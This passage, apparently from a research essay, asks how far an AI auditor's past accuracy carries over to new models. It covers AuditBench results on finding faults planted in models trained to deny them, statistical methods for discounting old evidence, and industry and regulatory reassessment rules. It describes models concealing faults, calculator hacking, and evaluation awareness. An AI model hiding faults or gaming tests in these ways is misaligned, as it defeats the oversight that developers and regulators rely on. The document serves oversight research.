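| Extra tool | Success rate |
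|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, Anthropic's automated tester | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

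The helper was another AI model that wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without this helper, the auditor often used the tool badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have had the model continue raw text, it never did. Other tools did harm. For example, models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. Someone who judges a tool only by whether its output contains the right clue may therefore badly overestimate what an investigator will achieve with it, so the record that matters is the investigator's record when using the tool.

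How the researchers trained the fault into a model mattered about as much as which tool the auditor used. Some models learned the behaviour from 40,000 invented documents describing it, others from 3,000 example conversations. To keep the models from confessing, the researchers trained them all on answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and for some models also penalised answers that did. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and no penalty, and 22.2% of the time on models trained with conversations and the penalty. On the latter group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

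That difference affects how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a fault. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault and the auditor never raises a false alarm. A clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 5% if the auditor finds 51.3% of faults, but only to about 8% if it finds 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of training best represents future frontier models, so an auditor with this record can't tell which figure applies to them.

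The 56 models also amount to fewer than 56 independent cases, since they share 14 behaviours and one base model. Because every one has a planted fault, the success rates don't show how often the auditor would report a fault in a sound model. An examiner could measure that by including models without planted faults and letting the auditor answer "nothing found".

### How the planting affects the search

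A fault is easier to find when a model shows it more often, so the differences in AuditBench might partly reflect how strongly each model had learned its behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that, with few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

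Success rates still differed widely depending on how the quirk was trained into the model. With the help of an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, an AI investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. But when the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise, the rate averaged only 10.8%. It averaged 16.3% for "students", fresh models that learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. Among students of models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the average was 5.6%.

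Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts are stylistically odd and leave a trace that a student model doesn't inherit. If so, auditors succeed on ordinary planted-fault models partly by detecting the planting. The study's models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were benign, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to frontier models. But the differences between training methods were large enough that a success rate from one method shouldn't be quoted alone.

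In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) looked for properties of a planted-fault model that would predict how much an audit reveals. They argue that such a model should show the planted behaviour, keep the abilities of the model it was made from, and otherwise write and process text as that model does. By their count, none of 11 earlier works had measured all of these properties, and three, including AuditBench, had measured only the behaviour. Many planted-fault models are damaged in other ways, and some can barely hold a conversation, which changes what an auditor can learn by talking to them.

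The researchers then built their own set of medical models, each with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models three times each. It identified the racial bias best and the age bias worst. When it could only talk to the models, it did much better on those that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

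A model's resemblance to the original predicted how much the tools revealed, but the direction depended on the bias. For the racial bias, models that had kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more, with a correlation of 0.49 between accuracy and the share of relevant words that one tool extracted from their internal activity. For the gender bias, models that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less, with a correlation of −0.40. Wang and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. Still, they suggest that a more realistic planted fault isn't always harder to find, so an examiner can't correct for an unrealistic test by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's score.

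### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones, for several reasons. The auditor in AuditBench knew there was something to find, whereas someone assessing a new model doesn't. The most successful tools may also have depended on how the researchers planted the fault. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When the auditor made it write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations were full of such users. A fault that arose by accident over months of varied training might leave no such clue. The best results in the study by Szablewski and colleagues generally came from comparing the model with a version from before the fault was planted. A developer investigating a natural fault often has no clean version for comparison.

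But Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny the fault under questioning, and most natural faults get no such training. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, for example, was fairly common, and nothing suggests that the model had learned to conceal it. An auditor with a poor score on AuditBench might do quite well on faults like that. AuditBench results are least reassuring for a capable model that hides its aims on its own initiative, because such a model would choose what to hide and from whom, unlike a model trained on a few thousand examples of not confessing.

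Planted faults also have to be ones that somebody has thought of. The test does measure open-ended search to some extent, because the auditors don't know the answer. But the examiner chose that answer and had to be able to describe it in a sentence so that a judge could recognise a correct guess. It's hard to imagine anyone planting calculator hacking before a model had done it. Examiners and auditors who have the same training and read the same papers will tend to overlook the same possibilities, and the test can't reveal a blind spot they share.

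Testing auditors on natural faults that were discovered later can partly fill this gap. OpenAI's retrospective audit of GPT-5.1 was a test of this kind. An examiner could collect such cases, give auditors the old models without saying what was wrong, and see whether the auditors who do best on planted faults also do best on these. None of the three studies of planted-fault models made that comparison, so it is still an assumption that success on planted faults carries over to natural ones. Even a positive result would apply only to natural faults that someone eventually noticed.

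### Rebuilding the test for each model

Examiners can make new tests with known answers, which gives these tests an advantage over a record of past releases. In Cooke's method, each panel answers new calibration questions along with the target questions, so its accuracy is measured at the same time as it gives its judgment. Similarly, a developer could plant faults in copies of its newest model and score its auditors on them before deciding whether to release the model. If auditors lose accuracy on more capable models, as AI judges do, the new scores would show it.

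This is already partly practical. Sheshadri and colleagues released their training pipeline with the models and made a second set from a different base model, Qwen 3 14B. Szablewski and colleagues recommend student models as a cheap source of hard cases. The faults also have to change, because AuditBench's 14 behaviours are now public. An auditor that had memorised the list could name the same ten every time and succeed on 40 of the 56 models (71%), more than the best tool did.

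The test also has to use the new model itself. Szablewski and colleagues found that the order of the training methods, from easiest to hardest to audit, sometimes changed when they switched from one small base model to another, so scores from an older or open model are a poor substitute. Outside assessors would therefore need the developer to train the copies or give them access to do so. The developer could then make its auditors look better by choosing an easy way to plant the faults. Publishing the score for each training method separately would make this harder to hide.

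## Calculating how much of a record carries over

An assessor with three scored calls on a new model may have dozens on earlier ones. Counting the old calls in full assumes that nothing has changed, while ignoring them wastes evidence that took years to collect. Safety engineers and statisticians have developed ways to give older evidence partial weight. Four of these methods, from software reliability, machine learning theory and clinical trials, can be adapted to an assessor's track record.

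### If the assessor is probably no worse

When engineers replace the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, the old version has a long record and the new one has almost none. The engineers usually believe the new version is better, but they can't be certain. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what the engineers can safely conclude.

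Let *p* be the old version's failure rate and *c* the engineers' confidence, between 0 and 1, that the new version's rate is no higher. If they are right, the new rate is at most *p*. If they are wrong, they don't know how much worse it is, so a cautious calculation assumes that the new version always fails. The expected failure rate is then at most

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*.

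To adapt this to an assessor, let *p* be the error rate on earlier models and *c* the confidence that the error rate on the new model is no higher. With *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.9, the bound is 0.145, so an assessor who was wrong once in 20 calls on earlier models could be wrong nearly three times in 20 on the new one. Most of the bound comes from the 10% chance that the new error rate is higher, so cutting the old error rate from 5% to 1% would lower the bound only to 0.109.

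A short record adds to the doubt because it leaves the old error rate uncertain. If α is the chance that the old rate was above *p*, the bound becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)(*c* − α). An assessor with 59 correct calls in a row can claim 95% confidence in an error rate below 5%. Treating that confidence level as α = 0.05 raises the bound to about 0.19.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics should apply when a system stays the same and its surroundings change. This is closer to the position of an assessor who keeps the same methods while the models change. As a caution, they cite the engineers who reused guidance equipment from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it.

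New AI models are often harder to judge. All nine AI judges that Singh and colleagues trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, so a *c* of 0.9 would have been far too high for them. A more defensible claim is that the error rate won't rise by much, since those judges' performance fell by at most 6.2 percentage points. Someone might therefore be 90% confident that a 5% error rate will stay below 12%, which gives a bound of 1 − 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.21.

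It is very pessimistic to assume that an assessor who has got worse is always wrong, but a little new evidence corrects most of this. With *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.9, a single correct call on the new model lowers the worst-case expected error from 14.5% to 7.5%, because an assessor who was always wrong couldn't have made it. Five correct calls lower it to 5.7%. It never falls below 5%, however many correct calls follow, because an assessor who is "no worse" may be exactly as good as before.

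The main weakness is *c*, which influences the answer more than anything in the record. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had expressed such a belief as a number.

### Why reusing the old estimate is optimistic

Suppose that *c* is 1, so the assessor is certainly no worse than before. Littlewood and colleagues showed that starting from the old beliefs about the assessor's error rate and updating them with calls on the new model is optimistic, even though it seems cautious.

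An invented example shows why. Based on the old record, an observer thinks the assessor's error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. The assessor then makes an improvement that would lower a 20% rate to 10% but leave a 2% rate unchanged. The table compares what the observer should expect with and without this improvement.

| | Old beliefs reused | Beliefs after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Possible error rates, equally likely | 2% or 20% | 2% or 10% |
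| Expected error rate before any new calls | 11% | 6% |
| Expected error rate after 20 correct calls | 2.3% | 3.2% |

Twenty correct calls in a row almost rule out a 20% error rate, because an assessor with that rate would get them all right only about 1% of the time. An assessor with a 10% error rate would do so 12% of the time. Once a mediocre assessor has improved from 20% to 10%, the same 20 calls are less reassuring because they do less to distinguish that assessor from a good one. An observer who still assumes the old error rate will be too confident after the new calls, even though that assumption seemed pessimistic at first.

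The gap can grow with more testing. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the old system fails about once in 1,000 demands on average. After 100,000 demands without a failure, reusing the old beliefs gives the new system an expected failure rate of about 9 per million, compared with the cautious figure of 26 per million.

### When more old evidence lowers confidence

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extended the method to claims that a failure rate is below some limit. It also described six situations in which engineers have reason to believe that a change made things no worse. In one, they add an independent safety monitor to an existing system, so the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too. An evaluation team could similarly keep its old tests, add new ones and flag a problem if either set finds a fault. The combined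 tests would catch every fault that the old tests would have caught on the same model, though they would raise more false alarms. But the old tests may still work less well on a new model than they did on its predecessors.

Salako and colleagues illustrate a surprising consequence of the extension with a self-driving car that moves from one city to another. The company wants to show that the car causes fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles. It starts out 90% confident that the car meets a target 100 times stricter in each city, and 95% confident that the car is at least as safe in the second city as in the first.

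By this formula, about 460 million miles without a fatality in the first city would justify 94% confidence that the car meets the required standard in the second, before it had driven there. Ten billion such miles would justify only 86%. Confidence falls because the company's stated beliefs leave open that the car is almost perfect in the first city and just short of the required standard in the second. As miles without a fatality accumulate in the first city, this possibility becomes more likely relative to the more natural one that the car is very good but imperfect in both.

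Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience wouldn't support such a belief. They reply that the company should then look for evidence against it and add that evidence to its stated assumptions. The possibility is less far-fetched for AI assessors, since a flawless record may only mean that the earlier models were easy to judge.

A later paper, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), calculates how much evidence from one context counts in another. Its example is a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and now has to operate in summer. In that example, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. The calculation assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, on the grounds that difficult conditions made up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter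 ones. That is a sensible reason for confidence, but the paper gives no formula for getting from those percentages to 90%.

### Allowing for unfamiliar cases

A second calculation starts from the cases instead of the assessor. The total variation distance, *d*, between the old and new cases is the largest difference in how often any group of cases occurs in the two sets. It is 0 if the sets have the same make-up and 1 if they have no cases in common.

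One such group consists of the cases the assessor gets wrong. As Mohri, in *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, shows, the change in the error rate is simply the change in how common that group is. It can't be larger than *d*, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + *d*.

Suppose 20% of the new cases are of a kind the assessor has never seen and the other 80% are like the old ones. Then *d* is 0.2, and a 5% error rate can rise to at most 25%. Calculating the error rate directly gives a slightly lower limit of 24%, because the assessor is wrong on 5% of the familiar cases and, at worst, all the unfamiliar ones (0.8 × 5% + 20%). If the assessor gets half of the unfamiliar cases right, the error rate is 14%.

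This assumes that the right answer to a familiar-looking case hasn't changed. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) adds a separate term to its bound for such changes. AI assessors need this term because of evaluation awareness, which in the earlier example raised the chance that a model passing a test was harmful from 2% to 9%. The transcripts of the passes may look exactly as before, so someone who compared only the transcripts would find no distance between the old and the new, even though "safe" calls were wrong more than four times as often.

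The distance is also hard to measure. Ben-David and colleagues note that no one can estimate it accurately from limited samples without assumptions about the data. They instead mix equal numbers of old and new cases and train a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to tell old from new. If the classifier is right a share *s* of the time, the estimated distance is 2*s* − 1. A classifier that is right 60% of the time gives a distance of 0.2, and one that can only guess gives 0.

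With AI models, this method will often give a distance close to 1. A classifier could probably recognise a new model's transcripts from their writing style, which may have nothing to do with whether the assessor judges them correctly. The bound would then allow any error rate up to 100%. The method's main weakness is that it counts every difference between old and new cases as if it could cause mistakes. A classifier that uses only features relevant to the assessor's judgment would give a smaller distance, but somebody has to decide which features those are.

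### Weighting calls by relevance

A third approach is to count some past calls more than others. Suppose an assessor has made 40 calls, 36 on chat models and four on agents, and the new model will work as an agent half the time. Each group should then carry half the weight, so each agent call gets a weight of 1/8 and each chat call gets 1/72. If the assessor was right on 34 of the chat calls and two of the agent calls, the unweighted accuracy is 90% and the weighted accuracy is 72%.

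The weighted figure is less reliable than one based on 40 equally weighted calls, because so much of it depends on four of them. The effective sample size shows how much less:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 1 ÷ (4 × (1/8)² + 36 × (1/72)²) = 14.4. The 40 calls therefore provide about as much information as 14 equally relevant ones, and the margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be if all 40 were equally relevant. If a single agent call had gone the other way, the estimate would have moved by 12.5 percentage points. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that results based on weighted data can become very unstable when the effective sample is small.

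Age is another common basis for weights. If each model generation counts half as much as the one after it, and the assessor makes the same number of calls on each, the effective sample can never exceed three generations' worth of calls, no matter how long the record is.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much weighting can help. They studied conformal prediction, a method that uses the size of past errors to put a range around a new prediction. If the new case comes from the same population as the old ones, a range designed to contain the true answer 90% of the time will do so. If not, the loss is at most

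(*w*₁*D*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*D*ₙ) ÷ (1 + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ),

where *w* is the weight of each past case, between 0 and 1. *D* measures how much swapping that case with the new one would change the data. For independent cases, it is at most 2*d* − *d*², with *d* the total variation distance between the two.

A forecaster might have 40 past predictions of benchmark scores, four of them recent, with *d* at 0.05 for the recent predictions and 0.2 for the others. With equal weights, the loss could be as much as 33 points, so a 90% range is guaranteed to contain the score at least 57% of the time. Giving the recent predictions a weight of 1 and the others 1/9, so that each group again counts for half, raises the guarantee to 70%. These are worst cases, and the real loss may be much smaller. Barber and colleagues require fixing the weights in advance. Someone who chose them after seeing which predictions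 had succeeded could give the failures almost no weight.

Reweighting corrects only the mix of cases, which is its main weakness. It assumes that an assessor who was right on half of the earlier agents will be right on half of the new ones. It also can't help with kinds of cases missing from the record, since there are no calls to reweight. Ben-David (2010) showed that reweighting old data to match new cases can greatly increase the error of a prediction rule trained on that data.

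### Counting each old call as a fraction

Researchers running a clinical trial often have results from an earlier trial of the same drug that they want neither to ignore nor to trust fully. The power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, lets them choose how much weight to give those results. It raises the likelihood of the old data (the probability of getting those data for a given success rate) to a power *a* between 0 and 1.

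For a record of right and wrong calls, this has a simple meaning. If an assessor's true accuracy is *q*, the likelihood of 19 right calls and one wrong is *q*¹⁹(1 − *q*). Raising that to the power *a* has the same effect as observing 19*a* right calls and *a* wrong ones. At *a* = 0.25, the 20 old calls count as five. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally plausible at the start (a uniform prior), the estimated accuracy is

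(1 + *a* × old right calls + new right calls) ÷ (2 + *a* × all old calls + all new calls).

The table shows the estimates for this record before any calls on the new model, and after one right call and two wrong ones.

| Power *a* | Old calls count as | Before new calls | After one right, two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.875 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.675 |
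| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If an assessor's earlier record counts at full weight, their estimated accuracy is still 84% after they get two of three new calls wrong. Those calls lower the estimate twice as much when the record counts at quarter weight. The choice between the two weights changes the estimate by nine points before the new calls and by more than 16 afterwards, so the discount matters most when the new model starts to surprise the assessor.

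The main weakness is the choice of *a*. Statisticians have tried estimating it from the data, but Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) showed in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that the data can lower *a* substantially but barely raise it. They compared two trials of an antibiotic in which 70.9% of 302 patients and 71.5% of 270 had the outcome of interest. They started by treating every *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5, and the trials' close agreement hardly changed this. Even if the trials had been enormous and their results identical, the average would have risen to at most 0.6.

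Disagreement, on the other hand, can push *a* all the way to zero. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves that, for a broad class of models, any discrepancy, however small, will do this with enough data.

Pawel and colleagues suggest an intuitive reason why agreement has a weak effect. Two trials give only two observations of how much trials vary, however many patients they include. An assessor's old record and the calls on one new model are likewise only two data sets.

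### The best discount if the change were known

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the best *a*. It requires a measure of how different the old and new data are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*. If an assessor's accuracy was *q*₀ on the old models and is *q*₁ on the new one,

*D* = *q*₀ ln(*q*₀/*q*₁) + (1 − *q*₀) ln((1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)),

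and for a record of *N* old calls the best power is *a* = 1 ÷ (2*ND* + 1). "Best" means that it gives the most accurate probabilities for the new calls, under a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Multiplying *a* by *N* gives the number of new calls that the old record is worth. The table applies this to an assessor who was 95% accurate on the old models. The formula is only approximate for results as small as those in the bottom row.

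| True accuracy on the new model | Worth of 20 old calls | Worth of 100 old calls | Worth of 1,000 old calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 12 | 23 | 29 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Once accuracy has changed, the old record counts for at most 1 ÷ 2*D* calls, however long it is. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, a thousand old calls count for about as much as a hundred. So a very long record is a good reason for confidence only if the assessor's accuracy has hardly changed. Reznik also found that giving a large, incompatible record full weight is far worse than using no record at all.

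The best power for 20 old calls and a fall in accuracy to 80% is 0.21, close to the quarter weight in the earlier example. But calculating it requires knowing the accuracy on the new model, which is what we are trying to estimate. Reznik leaves the user to supply *D*. It doesn't have to be precise, because using twice the best power reduces accuracy very little.

### Why the record cannot supply the missing number

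Each calculation depends on a number that isn't in the old calls: the confidence *c*, the distance *d*, the weights or the power *a*. Better statistics can't remove this dependence. Suppose two assessors were each right on the same 19 of 20 old calls, but on the new model one will be right 95% of the time and the other 60%. Their records are identical, so any calculation that uses only the records must give both the same answer, which will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

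Examining new cases without knowing the right answers isn't enough to estimate an assessor's accuracy on them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about how the cases have changed, no method can estimate a classifier's accuracy on new ones, even with complete knowledge of the old cases and of what the new ones look like. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about collecting more new cases without their answers. An evaluation team could therefore read a million of a new model's transcripts without learning its own error rate on them.

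With added assumptions, assessors' accuracy on earlier models can be used to estimate their accuracy on the next. For instance, if the only change is in how common each kind of case is, their accuracy on each kind can be reweighted to match the new mix. But the evidence for that assumption has to come from somewhere other than their earlier judgments.

### Where the number could come from

Earlier changes of model are one source of evidence. Salako and colleagues would base the doubt about "no worse" on how often similar changes had made things worse. *ANPP* (2024) describes work that uses the variation between past data sets as a guide to the power *a*, and any variation in an assessor's accuracy between generations could be used the same way. Both methods treat each change of generation as one case, and both need many calls on each generation. They also assume that the next change will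 resemble the earlier ones, which is the original assumption of similarity applied to changes instead of models.

Tests with known answers can measure a change in accuracy directly. Suppose an auditor finds 45 of 50 faults that a developer planted in copies of its last model, but only 35 of 50 in copies of the new one. Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%, and by Reznik's formula even an unlimited number of old results would be worth only about four new ones. Since the auditor already has 50 new results, the old ones on planted faults add almost nothing. The comparison is more useful for discounting the auditor's record on natural faults, which planted ones can't fully replace. This requires that both kinds have become harder to find by about the same amount.

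The obvious way to estimate the weights and the share of unfamiliar cases is to look at the developer's plans for the new model. A developer knows whether it is about to sell an agent to hospitals, and a limited release can show what the first users do with it. But we can't tell from plans how well the assessor will handle the new uses, and people may use the model in ways the developer didn't expect.

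Often the only source left is expert opinion. *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) lists expert opinion and measures of conflict between old and new data as the two usual ways to choose the power. But an expert who says that *c* is 0.9 is judging a new model, and the reason for trusting that judgment may be the expert's own record on earlier models. The expert may also want a particular answer, as a developer's employee might before a release. Salako and colleagues call it "an unethical and dangerous practice" to choose whichever form of assumption gives the most favourable result.

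Littlewood and colleagues suggest working backwards from an optimistic claim, by calculating how much confidence in improvement it would require and then asking whether anyone could defend that much confidence. This makes the dependence on opinion easier to see. The table does the calculation for the claim that an assessor will be at least 80% accurate on a new model. The reweighting row uses the record of 40 calls, and the other rows use 19 right calls out of 20.

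| Calculation | Number the record can't supply | Value needed for 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No-worse bound | Confidence *c* that the error rate hasn't risen | About 0.84 or more |
| Distribution shift | Share of new cases of an unseen kind | About 16% or less |
| Reweighting | Share of the new model's work done as an agent | About 32% or less |
| Power prior | Power *a* | 0.2 or more |

People who can't agree on an exact value may still agree on whether it is above or below the threshold. The two bounds are calculated for the worst case of whatever is unknown, while reweighting and the power prior give estimates, so the same claim can pass under one calculation and fail under another.

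The value of *c* is probably the hardest to defend. Suppose an assessor's accuracy held up through all four earlier changes of model. With a uniform prior, the chance that it will hold up through a fifth is (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or about 0.83. Even this perfect record gives a value just short of what the claim needs.

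## Deciding when a record no longer counts

Few people could defend an exact probability that an assessor's accuracy will carry over to a new model, but companies and regulators still have to decide when to stop relying on old evidence. Several industries have rules on how far a new product can differ from an earlier one before its maker must show again that it is safe.

### Rules for AI models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Under its safety rules, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a developer can classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. Three conditions apply:

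- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability. The developer can disregard minor increases that add no material risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

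The classification spares the developer some work, such as appointing outside evaluators for that risk. A talk on *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains models of several sizes at once, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. This is a favourable case, since AI judges' accuracy also transferred better to weaker models than to stronger ones.

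The conditions are weaker on training, because benchmarks measure what a model can do and a developer may not know how a new training method has changed what it tends to do. The reference model also may not have had a full assessment. A developer can use any model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, if it knows enough about that model and has no reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

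Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a new analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. Because the comparison is with analysed models and not just the previous release, a series of small capability gains eventually requires a new analysis. If a model is no more capable and only its training or use has changed, the analysis can wait for the next regular risk report, due every three to six months.

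Earlier rules relied on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. OpenAI (2023) planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic counted months because it couldn't yet measure how much those improvements added.

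These triggers were easy to check but became less informative. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". Anthropic (2026) describes a related problem from 2024 in its log of policy changes. Its policy included a safety buffer for a sixfold scale-up, but the company couldn't confidently predict that far ahead with its techniques.

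Companies have since moved towards triggers based on capability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses early-warning tests, with alert levels that a model is meant to reach before it becomes dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It based this on a few days of test results and on expert assessments, so the decision to reassess depended partly on the kind of judgment whose reliability is in question.

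Companies may also have reasons not to declare that their own triggers have been met. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could force costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it.

### Medical devices and the 737 MAX

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier models. Other industries have more experience with arguments from similarity.

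The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices by comparing them with a device already legally sold. A new device is "substantially equivalent" if it has the same intended use and the same technology. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question.

The older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. If each device were 10% riskier than the last without anyone noticing, the tenth successor would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant reached American patients this way. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The EU Code seems to prevent such chains, because a reference model released since July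 2025 must have gone through the full assessment.

Aircraft makers rarely certify a new version from scratch. When a manufacturer significantly changes a certified aircraft, the areas affected by the change must generally meet current safety standards. A change counts as significant if, among other things, the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold.

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was a modified version of an aircraft that regulators first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat further forward and could make the nose rise too easily in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. Boeing designed MCAS for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings from a single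 sensor on each activated MCAS repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and correct it within seconds, using a procedure they knew from earlier 737s. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not reproduced the sensor failure, which also set off several other alerts. An international panel of regulators found that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents. Boeing also had a financial reason to stress the aircraft's similarity to earlier 737s, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training.

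The earlier 737s had a long and genuine record. The certification rule covers assumptions that no longer hold, so it might have caught the problem if someone had applied it to the pilots as well as the aircraft. An AI company makes a similar assumption if it expects staff to notice a misbehaving agent because they noticed earlier ones.

The table compares the rules. Its last column gives the change in an AI model that each could most easily miss.

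| Rule | Basis of comparison | Who decides | Change easily missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Risk scenarios, benchmark scores, known differences | Developer, which must justify the decision to the EU's AI Office | Training |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Capability relative to models already analysed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Training and deployment, until the next regular report |
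| OpenAI, 2025 | Chance of reaching a capability threshold | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | Training |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Early-warning test results | The company | Training and deployment |
| Compute triggers, 2023–2025 | Effective compute or time spent fine-tuning | The company | Deployment |
| US medical devices | Intended use and technology | FDA | Deployment, if "general assistant" counts as one use |
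| Changed aircraft | Design changes and certification assumptions | Regulator, which delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer | Deployment, especially how people respond |

### What a rule for assessors would need

All these rules govern evidence about a product. If a new model differs too much from the old one, its developer must gather new evidence, but the same people can gather it with the same methods, no matter how often they have been wrong.

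Under the EU Code, evaluators can qualify with a relevant PhD, a published test method or three years' experience. Anthropic looks for outside reviewers who have expertise, no conflicts of interest and reasons to be candid. Neither set of criteria requires checking how often a candidate's earlier judgments were right. Yet reputations built on experience and publications didn't track performance in the panels that Colson and Cooke reviewed.

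When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, the Code requires them to allow a safety margin that takes account of uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". It doesn't specify how much wider the margin should be after a poor record.

A rule about credibility would have to compare the cues assessors had then and have now, as well as the models. If a new model matches the old one on every benchmark but its written reasoning is harder to follow, the two may count as similar, yet a team that caught misbehaviour by reading the reasoning has lost its main cue. If a team instead looks for working exploits in a test network, its record may still count for a much more capable model, at least when the team reports finding an exploit.

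An assessor's record can also stop counting because the question has changed. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, assessors have to judge whether the safeguards will hold. Even a perfect record of judging what models couldn't do doesn't show how well someone judges safeguards.

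So a usable rule would require scoring the assessor's past judgments by topic and recording the cues and access each one relied on. It would also require checking whether the assessor has changed, and deciding in advance what happens if a comparison fails.

### Detecting a breakdown afterwards

A record can also lose its value without anyone noticing a relevant change. Economists face this problem when a forecasting model that fitted the past starts to fail. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed a test for it in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (2009). They calculate a "surprise loss" for each new forecast, which is its error score minus the average error score on the data used to fit the model. The test statistic is

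*t* = √*n* × average surprise loss ÷ *σ*,

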